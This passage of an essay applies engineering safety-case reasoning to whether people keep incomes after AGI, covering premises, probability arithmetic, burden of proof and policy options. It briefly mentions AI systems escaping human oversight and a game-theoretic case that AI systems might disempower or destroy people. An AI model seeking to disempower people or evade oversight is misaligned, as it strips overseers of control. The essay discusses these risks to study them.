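| What automated firms and their suppliers need as they grow | More human work, or human work at ever higher pay | Almost no human work, with no slowdown in growth | Necessity |
| Wages in jobs that machines can do entirely | Stay well above the cost of food and housing as machines get cheaper | Fall along with the price of the machines | Livelihood |
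| Human staffing where AI is cheaper and better | Customers keep paying extra for a person for many years | Staff disappear once habits and rules adjust | Livelihood |
| Young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI | Reach similar pay in other work within a few years | Stay behind, and older workers start to lose pay too | Livelihood |
| Price of an hour of machine time as the number of AI systems grows | Stays high because people keep finding valuable uses | Falls toward the cost of chips and electricity | Livelihood |
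| Income of households whose wages fall | Dividends or public payments make up the loss and continue for decades | Falls with their wages | Income |
| Profits of firms that AI systems run | Owners and voters can still redirect them | Go back into the firms, and nobody can stop it | Control |

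## What would a rigorous argument for keeping people in the economy have to show?

Today's data can't settle the question, so anyone who is confident about people's place in the economy has to rely partly on argument. Engineers have a similar problem when they must show that a reactor or aircraft is safe before it has run for decades. Many write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An assurance case is the same thing for any important property, such as security. The format suits claims about the economy because people who use it have to state what they are claiming, what each part depends on and which objections they haven't answered.

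### How a safety case works

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The engineer first defines "adequately safe" and "routine use," then lists the hazards, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. She makes a smaller claim about each hazard and keeps dividing the claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly.

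Even if she is right about all three hazards, a fourth that she forgot could make the pump dangerous, so the argument also needs evidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a condition like this a side claim. They also want engineers to search for "defeaters," meaning reasons to doubt the argument, and to record each one with the reply to it. Somebody must examine and knowingly accept any doubts that remain.

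Some objections are evidence that a claim is false, while others show only that the evidence for it is weak. If machines took over many industries and the displaced workers found no other jobs for decades, that would be evidence against the claim that people will always find new work. The objection that no past machine could do everything makes two centuries of high employment weaker evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that people will run out of work.

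Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Hawkins quotes the official inquiry, which called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People make a similar assumption when they treat past employment as proof that work is secure.

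Critics say that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice only evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find this objection credible, and add that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work well enough to justify their cost. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. That comparison is hard to interpret, because governments are more likely to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

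Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. An economist who expects people to keep their livelihoods could ask a pessimist to write one, and vice versa. But a countercase can't make up for missing evidence. There is only one world economy, so we can't run repeated tests on it as engineers can on a thousand pumps, and people may change their behavior when they hear the argument.

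### Stating the claim and its premises

"People will be fine after AGI" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that there is at least a 90% chance that, for 100 years after AGI arrives, at least 99% of people in every country will have enough income from any source to pay for food, housing and basic medical care. This version specifies which people the claim covers, what counts as remaining part of the economy, the minimum income they will have, how long they will have it and how certain the speaker is.

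Small changes to the wording can make a claim much easier or harder to support. At today's prices, paying every American $10 a day would take about 4% of US output, while paying everyone in the world that much would take about a quarter of world output. Supporting a claim about every country also requires explaining why countries with AI companies would send money to countries without them. Even a claim about 99% of the world's population leaves out about 80 million people.

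The next step is to list every premise, including those economists usually leave unstated. For this claim, the premises include how fast owners can copy AI workers and build hardware for them, whether AI systems can own property, and whether courts will enforce people's property rights against whoever controls the machines. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests a separate category of doubt for outside conditions that a system's developer can't control. Most of the important premises about the economy belong in that category. For example, a company that promises to pay dividends to the public can't guarantee that a future government will allow it to.

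The argument also has to name a mechanism that keeps people in the economy, because a claim like "society will adapt" doesn't explain why anyone would hire or pay a person. One example of a mechanism is that patients will see human doctors as long as the computing capacity for an AI appointment costs more than $800. People can check whether the price is still that high.

The mechanism has to give people more than the bare minimum, because prices can rise. Suppose a family has an income of $130 a day and spends $100 of it on necessities, including $40 on housing and energy. If machines bid up land and energy until the family's housing and energy cost twice as much, its necessities will cost $140 and it will fall short. With an income of $300 a day, the family could still cover its necessities if housing and energy cost six times as much.

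An argument that people will stay in the economy also has to account for how small risks add up over time. If an arrangement has a 1% chance each year of collapsing for good, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk has to be about 0.1%. No constitution or pension system has a long enough record to show that its risk is that low, even without AGI.

Finally, people who make such an argument should say in advance what would prove them wrong. Someone who expects human wages to hold up could agree to abandon that view if pay for jobs that machines can do entirely fell along with the price of machines for ten years. Without such a commitment, they could explain away any bad year as part of the transition.

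### Whether anyone gains by leaving

An arrangement that supports people can collapse if those who leave it gain an advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this reasoning to human oversight. As AI does more of the work, checking that work becomes scarce and expensive, so each firm has a reason to use AI without checking it properly. Measured output could then grow explosively while people lost control of what the economy was doing. Anyone who expects people to keep jobs as overseers therefore has to explain what would make skipping oversight unprofitable. Making firms pay for the damage their AI systems cause might be enough, if courts could trace the damage.

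In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that call for different solutions. In an arms race, both sides may prefer to stop, so an enforceable agreement would help both. But an agreement won't work with a rival that wants growth for its own sake, because stopping would give it nothing it wants. Others would have to prevent such a rival from arising or becoming powerful.

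Carlsmith thinks human labor will be "wildly uncompetitive" in the long run, so keeping it important would take massive limits on competition. He doesn't favor that. He warns that limiting competition can lead to tyranny, stagnation and protected monopolies, so the argument also has to show that the limits would not do more harm than they prevent. He also discusses a common vision in which AI systems do the work while human values direct it, as parents direct a security guard who protects their children. People could then keep control and income without competing as workers. He finds this vision problematic in many ways, and assumes it works only for the sake of asking whether good values could still lose out.

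In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values came from competition, through evolution. This is a reason to think that some of them, such as a willingness to cooperate, could survive among competing AI systems. Even if they did, people might have no income, because AI systems could cooperate with one another without supporting people.

### Possible, stable and reachable

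One consistent example is enough to show that people could remain part of the economy. If 100 people owned equal shares of machines that produced 1,000 units of output, and they received all of it, each would get 10 units without working, and nothing in economics rules this out.

The outcome is stable only if it recovers from disturbances. Suppose one of the 100 saves more than the others and becomes slightly richer. If she can use her wealth to change the rules in her favor, she will become richer still, and equal ownership may disappear. But if a tax on large fortunes brings her share back down, and she can't get rid of the tax, the arrangement can last.

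We may be unable to reach an outcome even if it would be stable once reached. The richest 1% of Americans own about half of all stocks, so equal ownership would require someone to persuade or force them to give up most of what they have. Taxing capital heavily before AGI could hurt workers, but waiting until afterwards could leave the owners powerful enough to refuse the tax. Patell shows that two rival states could both keep supporting their citizens, but not how almost two hundred states could reach such a bargain.

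Many economic models show only that an outcome is possible or where an economy would end up under fixed rules. Researchers who study stability treat it as unsolved. The call for a May 2026 workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still includes the question of whether any equilibria preserve human values that give no competitive advantage.

### Three arguments for keeping people in the economy

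The main arguments that people will keep a place each need several premises to be true at once:

| Argument | What has to be true | Sections that discuss the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People will earn enough | Human work stays worth more than the cost of living as machines multiply; hiring people doesn't cost more than their work is worth; good pay reaches most workers | "Does comparative advantage guarantee people a living?" and "What do economic models say if machines can do every task?" |
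| People will pay for people | Customers want enough human service to employ most people; they keep wanting it; they can tell people from machines; they have money from outside the human economy | "Will people keep work because other people want a human to do it?" |
| Owners and citizens will be provided for | People own the machines, or can tax whoever does; the income reaches everyone; somebody enforces these claims; countries that share survive competition | "Can an economy run without human customers?" and "Would ownership and law keep people in the economy?" |

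The argument that people will earn enough is weakest on the value of human work, because owners can copy AI systems and build more hardware, which could make machine time too cheap for people to compete with. Better technology could still raise wages, but its effect would have to outweigh the growing shortage of land and energy for the whole period the argument covers.

The least supported premise in the argument that people will pay for human work is that there would be enough demand for it. Spectators pay to watch people play chess, but nobody has measured how much patients or parents would pay for a human nurse or teacher if a machine were better at the job. And if customers' money has to come from dividends or public payments, the argument works only if people are already provided for as owners or citizens.

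The argument that owners and citizens will be provided for has the advantage of not requiring anyone to work. Its least supported premise is that governments will enforce people's claims to income, because every government that has protected property or paid pensions so far has needed human workers, soldiers and officials. If governments stopped enforcing those claims, even shareholders in the most profitable companies could lose their income.

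### How premises and routes combine

An argument with several well-supported premises can still be weak. If it needs five premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The 90% and the other probabilities in this and the following calculations are illustrations, not estimates of what will happen.

If the premises aren't independent, the probability that they are all true could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It would be 90% if they were all true or all false together, and 50% if no two could be false at the same time. For one small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components.

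Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying probabilities in this way for general use. The result shrinks as an argument gets more detailed, even if the detail makes the argument more convincing. The method also treats every part as essential, although some parts may support each other. They still see some value in numbers, because words can be ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. But before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

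Having several ways to succeed helps. Suppose wages, demand for human service, and ownership or public payments each have an independent 50% chance of providing people with enough to live on. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

But all three may depend on the same premise. Workers need to keep their pay, customers need money to spend, and shareholders need courts to enforce their claims. Suppose there is a 70% chance that property rights hold, that each route has a 50% chance if they do, and that nothing works if they don't. The chance that at least one route works is then

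0.7 × 87.5% ≈ 61%

If the 50% already includes the risk that property rights fail, each route has a 71% chance of working when property rights hold, and the overall chance that at least one works is about 68%. Adding more routes can't raise that overall chance above 70% if they all need property rights.

Safety engineers have found the same limit. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers software that has handled 4,603 demands without failing. If the test conditions match real use, engineers can be 99% confident that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. But if they are only 99% sure that the conditions match, their total doubt could rise from 1% to about 2%, and running more of the same tests could never guarantee a doubt below 1%. In the same way, a hundred economic models that all assume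 secure property can't make us more confident that property will be secure, so Kulveit's crucial considerations matter even when the mathematics is right.

The yes-or-no calculation can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a person needs $100 a day and can earn $60 by working and get $50 in dividends. The calculation would count both sources as failures because neither is enough alone, but together they provide $110. But "at least one route works" may leave out what people care about. If only public payments work, people keep an income but not a livelihood, and they may have very little control.

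### The case for exclusion

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts relentless displacement of workers, a collapse of wages and a concentration of economic power among AGI's owners. It calls AGI-driven automation inevitable, but also a challenge of "governance, policy, and economic design." If policy can change the result, wages may collapse without people being excluded from the economy in every sense. Showing that wages will collapse requires quite different evidence from showing that people will be excluded.

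An argument that people will be unable to live on wages would rest mainly on premises about cost. Machines would have to do nearly all work for less than a person needs to live on, owners would have to be able to build enough machines, and customers would have to accept them. These premises are fairly well supported if AGI arrives, though the timing depends on the price of hardware and robots, and nobody knows how strongly customers would resist.

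The claim that people will have no income at all also needs premises about competition and politics. Firms and states that stopped supporting people would have to outgrow those that didn't by enough to defeat or replace them. Governments would have to fail to secure even a small share of output for their citizens, and keep failing for the whole period the claim covers. The political premise has the least support. Governments have neglected people they didn't need, but they have also supported many who would never work again, and we have no general law for predicting which they would do after AGI.

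Pessimists' premises combine in the same way. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is only 12.5%. If all three also depend on property rights, which have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that they all fail rises to 39%. Pessimists can therefore argue for exclusion most efficiently by identifying a single event that would close every route, such as people losing control of the systems that enforce the law, rather than by refuting each route separately. But they then have to show that this event is likely, not just describe how it could happen.

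How much each side must prove also depends on how long it says its predicted outcome will last. A pessimist who says people will be excluded permanently must explain why no later government or generation could bring them back. It takes much less to show that people will be destitute for twenty years, although that would still be a disaster for those who lived through it.

### Who has to prove what

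A forecast shouldn't assume either side is right by default. If someone finds a gap in the argument that people will keep their livelihoods, we should become less confident that they will, but not confident that they won't, because the argument for exclusion may have a gap too. The right forecast may be a probability well away from 0% and 100%.

Deciding whether to take a risk depends on more than which outcome is most likely, because failing to prepare may be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. A family can buy fire insurance without believing that its house will burn down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will lose the equivalent of half of all output, and a public fund that costs 1% of output would prevent this. The expected loss without the fund is 5% of output, so the fund is worth its cost even though it will probably be unnecessary.

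Some lawyers and AI researchers want the companies that create a risk to prove that it is acceptable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case about nuclear tests. He argued that when damage might be irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on whoever might cause it, because they may have most of the information. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that certain risks stay below limits set by regulators.

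This reasoning works less well for the economy. An AI company knows more than others about what its systems can do and what they cost to run, so requiring the company to publish that information makes sense. But it doesn't know how employers, courts and voters in other countries will respond. Also, no single company would cause mass exclusion, since each might account for only a small part of the lost jobs. Governments are better placed to show that public payments could replace wages, because they would have to collect the taxes.

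The precautionary principle holds that authorities may or should act against a serious threat before they have proof. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, its weaker form allows restrictions but doesn't require them. Under that form, a government could prepare for a collapse in wages without first proving that one was coming, but it wouldn't have to.

We may still not know when to act. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for rules that would protect AI systems if they were likely enough to be sentient. Such a rule needs a threshold probability, but people may be too uncertain to say whether the probability of sentience is above it. Similarly, if a government planned to act only when the chance of a wage collapse exceeded 20%, and credible estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, it wouldn't know whether to act.

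Precaution can also do harm. Delaying AGI might protect people's jobs but deny them medical treatments that AGI would have discovered. The case for acting without proof is therefore strongest for measures that sacrifice little and would be useful even if people were going to remain part of the economy anyway, such as publishing better data on who owns the machines. A measure that would give up much of AGI's benefit needs much stronger evidence.

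### Predicting an outcome or choosing one

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases that rely mostly on tests of a finished system. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during tests. They want developers to start the safety case when the project starts and keep revising it for as long as the system is in use.

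An argument about people's place in the economy can work in the same way. If its weakest premise is that courts will protect small shareholders, the obvious next step is to look for laws and institutions that would make that protection more likely. Someone can think that people will probably lose their place if nobody acts, and still think that the right institutions would let them keep it. A reassuring forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. For example, if it assumes that governments will tax machine owners, voters may see no need to push for the tax, and it may never pass.

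Laws can change the incentives of people and AI systems. *AI rights for human safety* uses game theory to argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would harm both. It argues that giving AI systems certain legal rights could make peace more attractive. But if those rights included owning property, AI systems could come to own a growing share of the economy, so a law that reduces the risk of conflict might also weaken people's claim to income.

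People may also fail to choose their future at all. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* considers whether the agricultural revolution was a change that nobody deliberately chose. Farmers decided what to plant without anyone deciding that most people should farm. Similarly, each company could replace its workers while nobody decides how people should live afterwards.

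Governments could make some of these choices before they know what will happen. For example, they could pass a tax on capital now that takes effect only if labor's share of income falls below 30%. It would cost investors little while machines still needed workers, and citizens could get it passed while they still had leverage. But owners of capital might become powerful enough to repeal the tax just before it took effect, so its supporters would have to explain what would stop them.
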